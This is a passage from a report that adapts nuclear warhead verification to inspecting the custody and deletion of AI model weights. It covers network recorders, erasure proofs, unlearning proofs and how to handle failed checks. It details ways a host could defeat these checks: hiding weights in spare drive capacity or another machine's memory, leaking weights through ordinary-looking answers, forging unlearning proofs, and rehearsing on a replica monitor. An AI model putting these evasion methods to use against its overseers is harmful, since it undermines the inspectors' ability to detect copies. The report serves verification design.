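| 3. Custody to the room | Moderate / moderate to high | Moderate / moderate to high | Moderate | $6.5 million | $0.2 million per inspection |
| 4. Watching the work | Moderate / high | High / high | High | $6.5 million | $0.2 million per inspection |

The ratings are the Department of Energy group's judgement, and the costs are planning estimates for Pantex alone. Options 2 and 4 have the same confidence ratings, although the group describes option 4 as giving the most confidence. By these ratings, inspectors who control a fence learn about as much as inspectors who watch the disassembly and are less likely to pick up secrets, but they have to be at the plant all the time. Russia had accepted permanent inspectors at two sites before, after talks so difficult that senior officials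 had to step in several times, so the group rated the chance of Russian agreement to option 2 as low.

### Guarding a gate against small things

Inspectors under earlier treaties watched gates for missiles. A missile needs a heavy truck or a rail car, so they could ignore anything smaller. Some warhead components would fit in a glove compartment or under a coat, so inspectors at a dismantlement plant would have to check people, parcels and cars, and continuously watch the rest of the fence. Random searches would disrupt the plant less but give less confidence.

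The group proposed fencing off only a section of Pantex's dismantlement area, with up to 11 disassembly bays and four cells. Pantex also maintains the warheads that the United States is keeping, and a fence around the whole area would have opened that work to inspection. Inspectors would search the section thoroughly once, before monitoring began, in case the host had hidden pits there. After that, warheads would only enter the section and components would only leave it. Preparing the section would take up to two years. The group also saw advantages in a separate site used only for monitored dismantlement.

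A weight file is much easier to smuggle than a pit. A trillion weights of 8 bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Someone could also send the file out over a network cable without the guards at the door noticing. Inspectors would therefore have to guard both the building and its network connections.

### From containers to servers

The table extends the nuclear measures to weights. The comparison is an inference, although computing researchers have proposed some of the counterparts.

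| Measure for warheads | Counterpart for weights | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed container | Isolated server with a tight limit on outgoing data | A model in use has to send answers out |
| Guarded gate | Recorder on every network connection, and searches at the doors | Connections and devices that inspectors have not found |
| Search of the room | Search of the site for undeclared storage and links | Copies that left before the search |
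| Movement record | Chain of commitments, with one entry per event | Events that the host does not enter |
| Spot check in storage | Hash of a stored file that the inspector picks | Copies in other places |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for organisations that hold AI models, describes something close to a sealed container. Its "Weight Enclaves" are isolated zones with hardware that limits how much data can leave per second. The limit works even if nobody notices an attempted theft. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about 93 days to leave. Operators can stay within the limit by doing data-heavy work inside the enclave and sending out only the results. Rinberg and colleagues report that Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic to protect its weights. They also suggest allowing outgoing messages only in reply to incoming ones.

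Developers use these limits to guard against thieves, but in an inspection the developer itself might take the copy, and it owns the hardware that enforces the limit. The inspector would have to authenticate that hardware and make sure that no other connection bypassed it. A seal on the server's case, like the glitter seals in the Norwegian exercise, could show that nobody had opened it, but the data could still leave through the cable. The Department of Energy group similarly worried more about ways to defeat small nuclear containers than about ways to defeat their seals.

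### A passport for each warhead

Perry and Zhukov propose a "Warhead Passport" that is a detailed model for the movement record. Whenever something happens to a warhead, its owner records the time, the place, the warhead's status, the operation, the staff involved and the identities of certain parts. The owner hashes each field with a secret random value, then hashes the results together in pairs until one short value remains. The owner sends this value, called the commitment, to the other country.

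Each entry also includes the commitment to the previous one. In simplified form,

*C*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *C*ₙ₋₁),

where *C*ₙ is the new commitment and *H* is the hash function. If the owner later changed an old entry, its commitment would change and the next link would no longer fit. Because neither country fully trusts the other's cryptography, *H* joins the output of an American hash function to that of a Russian one. A forger would have to break both.

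The owner sends a zero-knowledge proof with each commitment, showing that the new entry follows from the last one under the treaty's rules. Perry and Zhukov give the example of a rail journey across Russia that must take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, Russia cannot produce the usual proof. It has to mark the entry as an exception and reveal the reason, which the United States can accept or refer to a joint commission.

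At agreed intervals, each country can also pick one of the other's commitments and ask to see some of its fields. Suppose the United States reveals that an entry records maintenance at Pantex and reveals the link to the entry before it. Russia then knows that both entries concern the same warhead and that the warhead was already at Pantex, because maintenance doesn't move it. Without such links, the commitments do not show which entries concern the same warhead or even how many warheads there are.

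In tests, preparing an entry's proof took about 37 minutes, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. At 10,000 events a day, the rate Perry and Zhukov assume when estimating storage, the countries would need about 260 machines like the one in the tests, running around the clock, to prepare the proofs.

The entries come from each country's own inventory database. Perry and Zhukov argue that states keep these databases accurate because an error could mean a lost weapon, and because satellites might expose a false second set of records. Their argument about incentives is reasonable, but a false entry consistent with the rules would still pass. Perry and Zhukov expect on-site inspections to continue alongside the passport.

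A developer could keep a similar chain for weights, adding an entry whenever it saved, moved, converted, loaded or erased a file. The rules might require, for example, that no site load a file unless an earlier entry recorded its move there. But an unrecorded event would be much harder to discover than it is with warheads. If a host moves a warhead without making an entry, an inspector who spot-checks the recorded location will find it empty. Copying a file without recording it leaves the original in place and every link in the chain valid, so the inspector needs separate evidence of what has left the site.

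### Recording what crosses the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues propose to collect that evidence with a recorder on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The recorder intercepts each message on its way in or out and standardises the parts around the content, where a sender could hide signals.
2. It hashes the content and sends only the hash to the inspector. An optical splitter gives the host a copy, so the host can check that nothing else goes out.
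3. The host stores the content for as long as the agreement requires.
4. Later, a secure evaluation environment checks a random sample of the records against the host's declared work, much as in Cankaya's cross-check.

Some of the standardised parts have to be random, and a side that chose the random numbers alone could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the recorder uses a combination of the two.

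*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that the parts for a data centre with 200,000 processors would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the cost of the data centre, even with 100 times the expected traffic. Financial markets already use similar equipment to keep exact records of trading, and the German stock exchange has installed dozens of the devices. The complete recorder for AI data centres is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues say security specialists need to test it.

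The inspector would check only a sample of the records. If a share *p* of them is false and a check always exposes a false one, then *k* random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of catching a host that misreports 0.1 percent of its records. As with the plutonium containers, the sample does not have to grow with the total number of records.

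Checking a random sample of records protects well against a host that cheats routinely, but poorly against one that cheats once. Cankaya estimates that a data centre with 200,000 processors would exchange about 600 gigabits per second with the outside world, or about 6,500 terabytes a day. A one-terabyte weight file would make up about 0.015 percent of a day's traffic. If all records were the same size, 3,200 checks on that day's records would have a 39 percent chance of hitting part of the file. An inspector who did not know which day the file was sent, and spread the same number of checks over a month, would have less than a 2 percent chance. Raising that to 95 percent would take about 580,000 checks over the month. A simple automatic test on every record, such as a limit on data that replay cannot explain, would be better at finding a single large transfer.

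Ordinary-looking answers can also carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a one-terabyte model could leak out in under three days despite statistical replay checks, in the worst case where a data centre of this size is fully in use and the host controls every answer. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking a model's answers can limit leaks but cannot eliminate them.

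More recorders could go inside the data centre, between the storage and the processors, to show when the host loaded or saved a model. Cankaya estimates that they would cost 0.3 to 0.5 percent as much as the data centre. An inspector could compare the recorders' logs with the host's chain of commitments and ask about any load that had no entry. The cheapest version would split the light in a fibre, and it is not yet clear whether this would work, because splitting the light weakens the signal that the data centre needs.

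These recorders cover only the cables they are installed on. Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical search for other transmitters to separate measures, and their design does not address undeclared data centres.

### One copy is enough

Plutonium custody can tolerate small failures. The Trilateral Initiative's working group worried about a host diverting 1 percent of its material, and a host that diverted less than that would still have given up more than 99 percent. But a host that secretly takes one copy of a weight file still has all the weights.

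Suppose a store of 500 plutonium containers has a 0.1 percent chance each day of a lapse in which one container disappears. The expected loss over a year is about a third of a container, or less than 0.1 percent of the stock. A weight store with the same daily risk has about a 31 percent chance of at least one lapse in a year, and a single lapse is enough to lose the whole model.

A lapse in monitoring weights is also harder to repair. If inspectors find a broken seal on a plutonium container, they can measure the contents again, and a good match with an earlier measurement is evidence that the plutonium is still there. A matching hash shows that a weight file is unchanged, but the file may still have been copied. Evidence of copying has to come from outside the file, for example from a broken seal or a record of outgoing data.

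Weights in use are particularly hard to guard. A warhead container can stay shut for years, but a public service loads its weights onto many processors and sends out data all day. At 600 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte file could be sent out in 13 seconds, so a limit that stopped it would also stop the service. A retired model on an isolated server would be much easier to guard. The server would only have to report that it was still working and that the file's hash had not changed. If its connection carried 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to send.

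A missed copy may do little harm until somebody runs it, and running a large model takes many processors. Inspectors who monitored the host's large data centres might therefore catch the copy in use. Baker discusses chips that sign a record of the work they do, but these records would not cover undeclared data centres. Chips that blocked forbidden work would also work in undeclared data centres, but Baker warns that making them tamper-proof poses major technical challenges. Neither measure would help if the host gave the copy to a state outside the agreement.

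### From which day, and at which sites

Monitoring a warhead only from the dismantlement plant onward cannot show what happened to it earlier, and the same is true of a model that already exists when monitoring begins. Its developer may have stored backups, sent the weights to several data centres or shared them with a partner, and inspectors cannot rule out any of this by searching one site.

Custody of a new model could start earlier than custody of an existing warhead. Inspectors could search a data centre and switch on the recorders before training begins, and the host could then train the model there from random starting values. Every version of the weights would then be created inside the guarded boundary. This procedure is an inference from the nuclear practice of searching a room before the warhead arrives. The recorders and searches would have to work without a gap throughout training,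 which can take months, and the host could still train a similar model elsewhere.

After such a start, an inspector could certify that between two dates, at named sites, the hashes of the declared files did not change, the searches found no undeclared devices or connections, and no more than a stated amount of unexplained data could have left. That amount could be a tiny fraction of the file for a model in isolated storage, but with today's methods it could exceed the whole file within days for a busy public service. The inspector could then certify only that the original was still there. The certificate could not cover the time before the first search, or undeclared copies at other sites, in either case.

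## What could an inspector confirm about deletion?

An agreement might also require a developer to erase a model, for example because it failed a safety test or the developer stole it. Warhead inspectors faced a comparable task in the Norwegian exercise of 2009. They had to confirm, without watching, that the host had dismantled a bomb. They first confirmed that the declared item was in its container and swept the room for other radioactive material. They then let the host work unseen, checked everything that came out, and swept the room again.

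The two sweeps guard against parts hidden in the room beforehand and material left there afterwards. Norway and the United Kingdom report that the sweeps took a long time. The inspectors used both gamma and neutron detectors because it is harder to shield hidden material from both than from one.

This method relied on the inspectors in Norway being able to follow a radioactive object out of the room and into storage. Deletion leaves no such object to follow, and an erased drive looks the same whether or not it ever held the model.

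### Five steps for weights

The procedure below adapts the nuclear method to weights. The adaptation is an inference, although computing researchers have studied the fourth step in detail.

1. Confirm the file. The host loads the weights into the secure evaluation environment, which checks their hash against the commitment.
2. List the storage. The host declares every device on the site that can hold data, including backup tapes, processors' working memory and the memory in network switches. Inspectors search the building and compare what they find with the list.
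3. Erase. The host stops the service, cuts the site's outside connections and erases the weights by whatever method it likes, unobserved.
4. Test the storage. Inspectors check that every listed device is full of data that they chose, which leaves no room for the weights.
5. Inspect what leaves. From the first step onwards, inspectors check outgoing data, people and equipment. They then search the building again for devices that they missed.

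The procedure has to cover the whole site because inspectors cannot tell from a matching hash which copy the host presented. If they tested only the drive the host pointed to, a second copy in the next rack would remain. They also have to clear the evaluation environment, including the inspector's own computer, which has just read the weights.

### Filling the memory

The fourth step relies on a proof of secure erasure, in which a device demonstrates that it has overwritten its memory. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the idea as a way to clear malicious software from cheap sensors. In the basic version, the inspector sends as much random data as the device can hold, which the device stores and then sends back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns every bit had no space for anything else.

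Filling 100 terabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, and sending everything back takes just as long. Perito and Tsudik shorten the reply by having the device return a short value computed from the random data. The computation needs a secret key, which is the last piece of the random data to arrive, so the device has to store everything else before it can start. With an ordinary hash, the device could compute the value as the data streamed past and store nothing.

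They also suggest checking only a random sample of the memory. The sample size the inspector needs depends on the smallest copy worth hiding. Rounding the weights of a one-terabyte model from 8 bits to 4 halves its size to 500 gigabytes. If the host kept that copy on 100 terabytes of storage, half a percent of the random data would be missing, and 1,000 random requests would have a 99.3 percent chance of finding a gap. A small model trained to imitate the original might need only 10 gigabytes. A 95 percent chance of finding a gap that small would take about 30,000 requests, which a computer can answer in minutes.

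### When the suspect owns the hardware

The proof assumes that the inspector knows exactly how much the device can store, that nobody has altered its hardware, and that it gets no outside help during the test. Perito and Tsudik also assume that a small program in read-only memory carries out the test. These assumptions are reasonable for a sensor infected with a virus, but much harder to defend in a deletion inspection, where the party suspected of cheating owns the machines. Perito and Tsudik note that software-only checks like this one cannot, in general, succeed against modified hardware.

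For example, a host could make a 16-terabyte drive report a capacity of 8 terabytes, fill the visible half with the inspector's data and keep the model in the other half. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of drives to check for this, but even unmodified drives have some hidden space. Solid-state drives carry spare memory cells to replace worn-out ones, and a computer cannot write to these directly. If spare cells came to 7 percent of the advertised capacity, 100 terabytes of drives would have 7 terabytes that the test could not reach. Cankaya lists the use of such leftover capacity as an open problem.

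Old data may also leave traces in the hardware. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) distinguishes this kind of test from permanent erasure, which has to withstand a laboratory examination of the device. Unlike removing a virus, deleting weights requires permanent erasure, because the host keeps the hardware and may have its own laboratory.

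Shredding the drives finely enough would avoid most of these problems. Drives cost little compared with AI processors, and inspectors could watch the shredding. Working memory loses its contents when the power is off, so the host could keep its processors after leaving them unplugged for a while. A proof of erasure is more useful when the host wants to keep its drives, or when inspectors need to repeat the check often.

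### Tests on AI hardware

Sending random data for a whole data centre is slow, so later designs send a short seed and have each device generate the data itself. Gil-Pons and colleagues describe serious drawbacks in some early versions. In one, the computing time grew with the square of the memory. Another was faster but could guarantee erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory, which would leave almost 97 of 100 terabytes without that guarantee.

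*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that relies on timing. The device computes a long series of values, each a hash of several earlier ones, and stores those that would take longest to recompute. The inspector then requests stored values at random and times the responses. A device that had discarded some values to make room for other data would have to recompute them and would respond too late.

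*Memory Wipes*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes tests of this method on an AI server with NVIDIA H200 processors. The server's main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond allowed for an answer. The firm arranged the data so that rebuilding any missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes. By that measure, a hidden processor 1.7 times as fast could rebuild the value in time, so this method also depends on knowing what hardware the host has.

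The device has to compute many intermediate values that it does not keep. If its 130 gibibytes of memory (about 140 gigabytes) were treated as a single block, it would compute more than 2,000 values for each one it stored, and the job would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks made the job much faster. The table compares times from several sources.

| What the test fills | Time | Basis |
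|---|---|---|
| A sensor with 644 kilobytes | About 1.5 minutes | Perito and Tsudik measured it |
| Working memory of one GB200 tray, a unit of a large AI computer | 43 minutes | Amodo Design scaled up its test results |
| A one-terabyte solid-state drive | 1 hour 35 minutes | Amodo Design measured it |
| 500 terabytes over a 400-gigabit link | 2.8 hours | Calculation, assuming that the drives keep up |
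| A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of drives | Over 24 hours | Amodo Design scaled up its test results |

The drives' write speed is the bottleneck. Amodo Design tested a drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged 160 mebibytes per second. At that speed, filling ten 10-terabyte drives would take about 17 hours, even if all ten were written at once. The firm is considering writing to drives in parallel and keeping storage separate from the processors.

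The program that runs the test also takes up some memory. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the test filled more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. Amodo Design expects to leave less than a gibibyte unfilled on larger systems. This is a tiny share of one machine's memory, but a thousand machines with a gigabyte unfilled on each could together hold a one-terabyte model. Switching all the machines off after the test would clear most of this unfilled memory.

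### Borrowed memory

A host could keep the weights on the machine under test and store the inspector's data on another one. Amodo Design therefore calls for filling every device at the same time, because the host could otherwise move the weights to a device that was not being tested. The host could also use machines outside the test. According to Cankaya, reading from a server's own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, and fetching data from another server over a fast network takes one or two. A limit of one millisecond would allow hundreds of such fetches. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in that time, so a machine up to 100 kilometres away could in principle complete the round trip before the deadline.

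Bursuc and colleagues address this by assuming that any outside helper is too far away to answer in time, which requires a tight time limit. Cankaya reports that nobody has yet shown that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Disconnecting the machines from one another would be easier in a deletion inspection, because the service has already stopped.

Inspectors could keep testing the hardware's memory after the erasure, a method researchers call memory pinging. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending challenges to AI processors at random times. Each challenge starts a calculation that needs a lot of memory and uses data already stored there, and the inspector checks both the answer and how long it took. If the host left its retired drives full of random data, a similar test could show that nobody had since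 overwritten much of it with another copy of the weights. Pinging cannot show this for machines that are back in use, because their memory has to hold other data.

### Unlearning is not erasure

Machine unlearning changes a model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data, such as private records or instructions for making a weapon. Parties to an agreement might accept unlearning instead of deletion of the whole model.

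The most thorough method is to retrain the model without the data and prove that each step was correct. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) considers such proofs impractical because they require too much computation, and notes that a developer can forge them. Training processes examples in random batches, and a dishonest developer can pick batches of permitted examples that push the weights in the same direction as the forbidden ones would. The developer can then produce a valid proof for a model that still contains what it was supposed to forget.

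Their own method avoids retraining. They designed it for a company whose model runs on customers' phones, where each phone adapts the model to its owner. The company sends the phone a list of weights to delete. The phone sets those weights to zero, adjusts the others by a fixed formula to recover lost accuracy, and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the instructions. For an image classifier, the proof took about two hours to produce, and the model kept about 99 percent of its accuracy on the owner's data. A small language model recovered about 70 percent of its original accuracy.

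Such a proof shows that the new weights came from the old ones by an agreed change. The phone needs the old weights to produce the proof, and the proof does not show that they have been deleted, so someone could still have the original model. If an agreement accepted unlearning, the inspector would still have to confirm that the old weights were erased, and would need separate tests of how well the unlearning had worked.

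### Copies that nobody declared

Even a perfect erasure test covers only the devices that inspectors know about. Inspectors can also miss hidden plutonium, but making plutonium leaves physical evidence. A reactor gives off heat, uses up uranium and produces radioactive waste, and inspectors can compare all of these with the host's records. For example, if a host's reactors must have made about 1,000 kilograms of plutonium and it can account for 950, the missing 50 kilograms could be measurement error or a dozen hidden pits. Inspectors couldn't tell which from the calculation, but they could use it to limit how much the host could be hiding.

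*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the methods that the IAEA combines for this purpose, including material accounting, inspections, environmental samples and satellite images. Ansari points out that the physical constraints on fissile material do not apply to copying weights. An inspector therefore has no fixed total to check the number of copies against. Computing records may show how many large models a developer has trained, but not how many copies of each exist. Ansari cites research suggesting that the size of the largest models may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect, but this helps only if someone is watching when it happens.

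Nuclear inspectors have mostly confirmed what hosts declared. In the Norwegian exercise, inspectors followed one of the ten bombs Torland had declared and did not check whether Torland had undeclared ones. The Trilateral Initiative would have covered only the plutonium each state chose to submit. Warhead verification therefore offers a method for checking a deletion at a known site but little help in finding copies elsewhere.

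A host that has erased every copy could also train the model again if it still has the data and code. That would take about as much computing as the first time, so inspectors would be more likely to notice it than a copied file.

### Evidence about copies elsewhere

Inspectors can compare the host's list of storage with records from the time of training. If the records show 40 copies of the final weights and the host presents 38 for erasure, the inspectors know to ask about the other two. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests requiring developers to keep auditable records and disclose selected ones on request. Scher considers this easier than placing auditors inside a company, but weaker as evidence. Inspectors could not use the records to find a copy that nobody recorded.

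Custody that begins before training provides stronger evidence of deletion, because every copy starts inside a boundary that inspectors watch. Even if outgoing data were limited to 1,000 bits per second, about 4 gigabytes could leave in a year. That is far too little for a one-terabyte model but might be enough for a smaller model that imitates it. Inspectors cannot guard a busy public service or an existing model this closely from the start. If the developer has published the weights, erasing its own copies achieves very little.

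People may know about copies that inspectors cannot find. Scher examines ways to uncover secret AI research; applying them to hidden copies is this report's inference. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective, and suggests secure reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A US programme for reporting financial misconduct pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants. To check deletion, they could interview the engineers who ran the backups separately and ask each where the copies went.

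A hidden file may need fewer accomplices than a hidden research project. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person who knows about a violation has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 64 percent if 20 people know, but about 10 percent if only two do. Whistleblowers are therefore probably more likely to expose a copy in use, which needs processors and staff, than one on a drive in a safe. Scher also considers having at least five employees from different divisions sign statements of compliance, but expects this to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

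The table lists the strongest claim each combination of evidence could support. A "useful copy" is one larger than a size the parties have agreed on.

| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| A matching hash, and the host's word that it erased the file | The host had the declared model on the day of the check |
| A matching hash and an erasure test of the listed devices | During the test, the memory that inspectors could reach on those devices had no room for a useful copy |
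| A matching hash, an erasure test or shredding of all storage, a site search and checks on everything leaving | No useful copy remained at the site, unless inspectors missed a device or hidden capacity |
| All of that, plus records, interviews and protected whistleblowers | No useful copy remained at the site, and inspectors found no sign of one elsewhere |
| All of that, plus custody since before training at a site with very little outgoing data | No useful copy exists anywhere, unless one got past the inspectors or the host trained the model again elsewhere |
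| An unlearning proof alone | The new weights came from the old ones by the agreed change |

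## What happens when a check fails, and how much confidence is enough?

The members of the Trilateral Initiative never decided what should happen if a container failed its test. Any large inspection programme would need an answer, because some of an honest host's containers will fail too. If a host submits 2,000 genuine containers and the measuring device wrongly fails 1 percent of them, about 20 will get a red light. The detector's data might show why, but the information barrier hides the data from the inspector and then deletes them.

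The inspector can learn little from the number of failures. An honest host would usually have between 11 and 29 by chance. A host that had replaced three pits with dummies would have about 23, which would look normal. With ten dummies, the total would be about 30. An honest host would have that many about 2 percent of the time, so the inspector would have reason to suspect the host but not enough evidence to accuse it.

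The chance that a failed item is a dummy also depends on how much the inspector suspected the host beforehand. In a hypothetical example, the device shows a red light for 90 percent of dummies and 1 percent of genuine items. After a red light, an inspector who expected one container in 1,000 to be a dummy should put the chance that this one is at about 8 percent, while an inspector who expected one in ten should put it at 91 percent.

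### Looking for the cause

The simplest response is to test the container again. If the failures are random, only one genuine container in 10,000 will fail twice, so a second test should clear nearly all of the 20. But a second test also gives a dummy another chance to pass. A dummy that fails each test 90 percent of the time will fail both only 81 percent of the time. Retesting does not help if the failure has a permanent cause, such as an unusually thick container wall or a pit close to the threshold. The host would also want to limit the number of retests, because repeated verdicts leak information.

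Inspectors can learn from the pattern of failures without asking for any secrets. If five detectors each measured 400 containers and one produced 15 of the 20 failures, that detector is probably faulty. The IAEA already avoids relying on single readings in its civil inspections. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the agency compares a state's reports with inspectors' findings and with outside information, such as news reports and trade data, before it reaches a conclusion about the state.

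Some failures would remain unexplained, and for these the parties would need an agreed order in which the host reveals more information. The steps below are inferred from the equipment and procedures that nuclear researchers have developed.

| Step | What it could settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a known source with the same device | Whether the detector has drifted or broken | Faults that occur only when the device is in secure mode |
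| Test the container with a second device | Whether the first device was at fault | Causes in the item or its container |
| Have the host disclose the container's construction and history | Whether an unusual wall or item type explains the result | Whether the host's records are true |
| Let a third party examine the secret data | Most technical causes | Whether both sides trust the third party, and whether it may lawfully see the data |
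| Have the host convert the item to an unclassified form under watch | Whether the declared plutonium is there | Whether it was ever a pit |

The last step would have suited the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to verify fissile material, not to show that an item was a warhead. It would be much less useful in a warhead inspection because it destroys the evidence that the item was a weapon component.

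A failed hash check on a weight file is easier to resolve. If a disk error has changed the file, the host can load a backup, and a matching hash shows that the backup is the declared model. The host could commit to the file in a million blocks, each with its own hash, so that one mismatch would suggest a storage fault and a mismatch in every block would suggest a different file. Some other failures would leave nothing to re-examine. If a hardware fault changed one of the service's answers months ago, every replay will disagree with the record, and it may be impossible to find out why. An hour's gap in a recorder's log could be just as hard to resolve, because copying a weight file leaves no trace in the file.

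*If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on Cankaya's design, suggests two ways to handle a failed check on an AI system. A neutral third party could keep its own computer in the secure evaluation environment and judge how serious the problem was, or a team of people could come and analyse the data. The essay treats the choice as political. Either way, the host would have to let another outsider's staff or equipment near its secrets when relations were already strained.

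### An excuse for cheating

Cankaya points out that a mismatch does not show what caused it. The cause might be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a program that misjudged an unusual case. A host that knew this could cheat and blame a malfunction.

This weakens an argument on which Cankaya's design relies. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell described a "covert adversary", which cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Such an adversary is deterred if

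*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the gain from cheating. But an alarm is costly to the cheat only if the other side blames it on cheating. If *q* is the chance of that (an addition to Cankaya's account), the condition becomes *p* × *q* × *C* > *G*. Suppose being caught costs ten times as much as cheating gains. A 50 percent chance of detection is then far more than enough. If the parties put nine out of ten real violations down to malfunctions, however, the effective chance falls to 5 percent, and cheating pays.

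Covert adversaries are easier to guard against when they have to cheat repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of exposure, a host that makes 60 attempts has about a 95 percent chance of being exposed at least once. But a host that wants to keep a forbidden copy of a model may need to succeed only once. Cankaya adds that an attacker could practise on a replica of the monitoring system and use only methods that had worked reliably there.

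Treating every fault as a violation would be just as damaging, because false accusations would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken American assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Cankaya's proposed system would screen millions of computations a day. At a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 checks, two million checks a day would produce 20 false alarms daily, as many as checking the whole plutonium store in the earlier example.

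Cankaya proposes testing the system thoroughly beforehand, so that both sides know which false alarms to expect, and agreeing on a series of increasingly revealing investigations that always ends in a finding of error or malice. Cankaya does not work out the steps, and asks what AI researchers could learn from nuclear, chemical and biological inspections. A definite finding may also not be possible every time. In the 2022 NuDiVe exercise, for example, nobody could establish afterwards whether material had left the container during the minutes it was unsealed.

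### Who raises the alarm?

The parties also need a way to discuss a failure before it becomes a public quarrel. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow set up commissions for this purpose. The commission under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, could not resolve the two sides' accusations against each other, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) concludes that states should take concerns to such commissions early and, where possible, in confidence, because positions harden once a dispute is public.

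A commission that handles complaints quietly works only if someone is willing to complain. According to a 2026 proposal for AI inspections from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, states tend not to demand a formal challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. Under the proposal, unusual patterns in computer use would therefore trigger inspections automatically.

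The two recommendations can work together if the automatic response is mild. For example, a technician could check a recorder after every gap in its log without accusing anyone. Sending a full inspection team after each of 20 daily false alarms would exhaust the inspectors and give the host good reason to leave the agreement.

### Two allies lose patience

The United States and the United Kingdom learned how people behave in such a system from joint exercises. A 1958 agreement allows the two countries to share classified weapons information, so a mistake in an exercise would not have given secrets to a rival. According to a joint report published by the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the first exercise took place in 2002, when an American team playing foreign inspectors visited the Burghfield warhead plant. Minor issues escalated into disagreement and mistrust before the teams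 began to compromise.

Small choices by the host affected how much the visitors believed. At Burghfield, staff had been briefed on what they could say and answered questions in their own words, and the visitors learned no secrets. At Pantex in 2006, the American hosts gave scripted answers, which protected information but made the British visitors wonder at first whether they were talking to real plant workers. The visitors became more confident as the hosts told them more.

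The largest exercise began in 2010 and ended with an inspection at Burghfield in November 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the United States played Tachonia, whose inspectors came to verify that Avalonia, played by the United Kingdom, had dismantled a warhead. The teams first negotiated which instruments and seals to use, and how. During the inspection, they surrounded the disassembly area with cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors, an arrangement they called a "Room-within-a-Room".

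The dispute started over authentication, the inspector's check that the equipment is genuine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell's account. The inspectors considered authentication their own business and did not expect to explain why they wanted a test or rejected a device. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a badly handled authentication could make an honest dismantlement fail. The inspectors found the hosts' questions intrusive and controlling. When the inspectors refused to answer, the hosts began to doubt that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

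Each team had a sound reason for its position. Telling the host exactly how a device will be examined makes it easier for a dishonest host to hide an alteration. But an honest host that knows nothing about the examination cannot defend itself if the device fails by mistake. The parties could agree in advance on who may ask for reasons and when. For example, inspectors could record their reasons under seal and open the record only if a test fails. This suggestion is an inference, and neither country reports having tried it.

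In an earlier joint exercise, held in California in 2005, American and British specialists measured secret and non-secret objects and then received a declaration about each one. The group had to agree whether its measurements were consistent with the declaration, inconsistent with it, or neutral, meaning that the group could not tell. The organisers then revealed what the objects were. An information barrier with only a red and a green lamp has to show neutral cases as either consistent or inconsistent. A third lamp for these cases would reduce false accusations, but a dishonest host could then try to trigger that lamp instead of the green one, so the parties would have to limit how often it could light up without consequences.

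### Trust and confidence

After their own exercises, Norway and the United Kingdom asked what inspectors mean by "high confidence" and how to measure it. They worked with King's College London to run six simulated inspections for students between 2013 and 2015. The researchers varied the technical information the students received and the human factors that might affect trust, and watched how the students' overall assessments changed. They collected evidence through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and comments made during the simulations.

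The study distinguished confidence, which is a judgement based on evidence, from trust, which is a belief that the other side means well. A state may trust an ally completely and still have little ability to detect cheating, and it may be very confident of catching a rival it distrusts. The two governments concluded that a verification system has to produce high confidence whatever the level of trust.

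In the exercises Norway and the United Kingdom ran, inspectors became more confident when they had isolated the declared items and kept custody of them, when they understood how the plant worked, and when the host helped without being asked. Ambiguous or inconsistent information made them less confident. The host's helpfulness is the least reliable of these signs, since a dishonest host can be helpful too. The two countries warn that familiarity can lead one side to mistake its trust in the other for confidence in the process. But an inspector familiar with the normal routine is also more likely to notice a departure from it.

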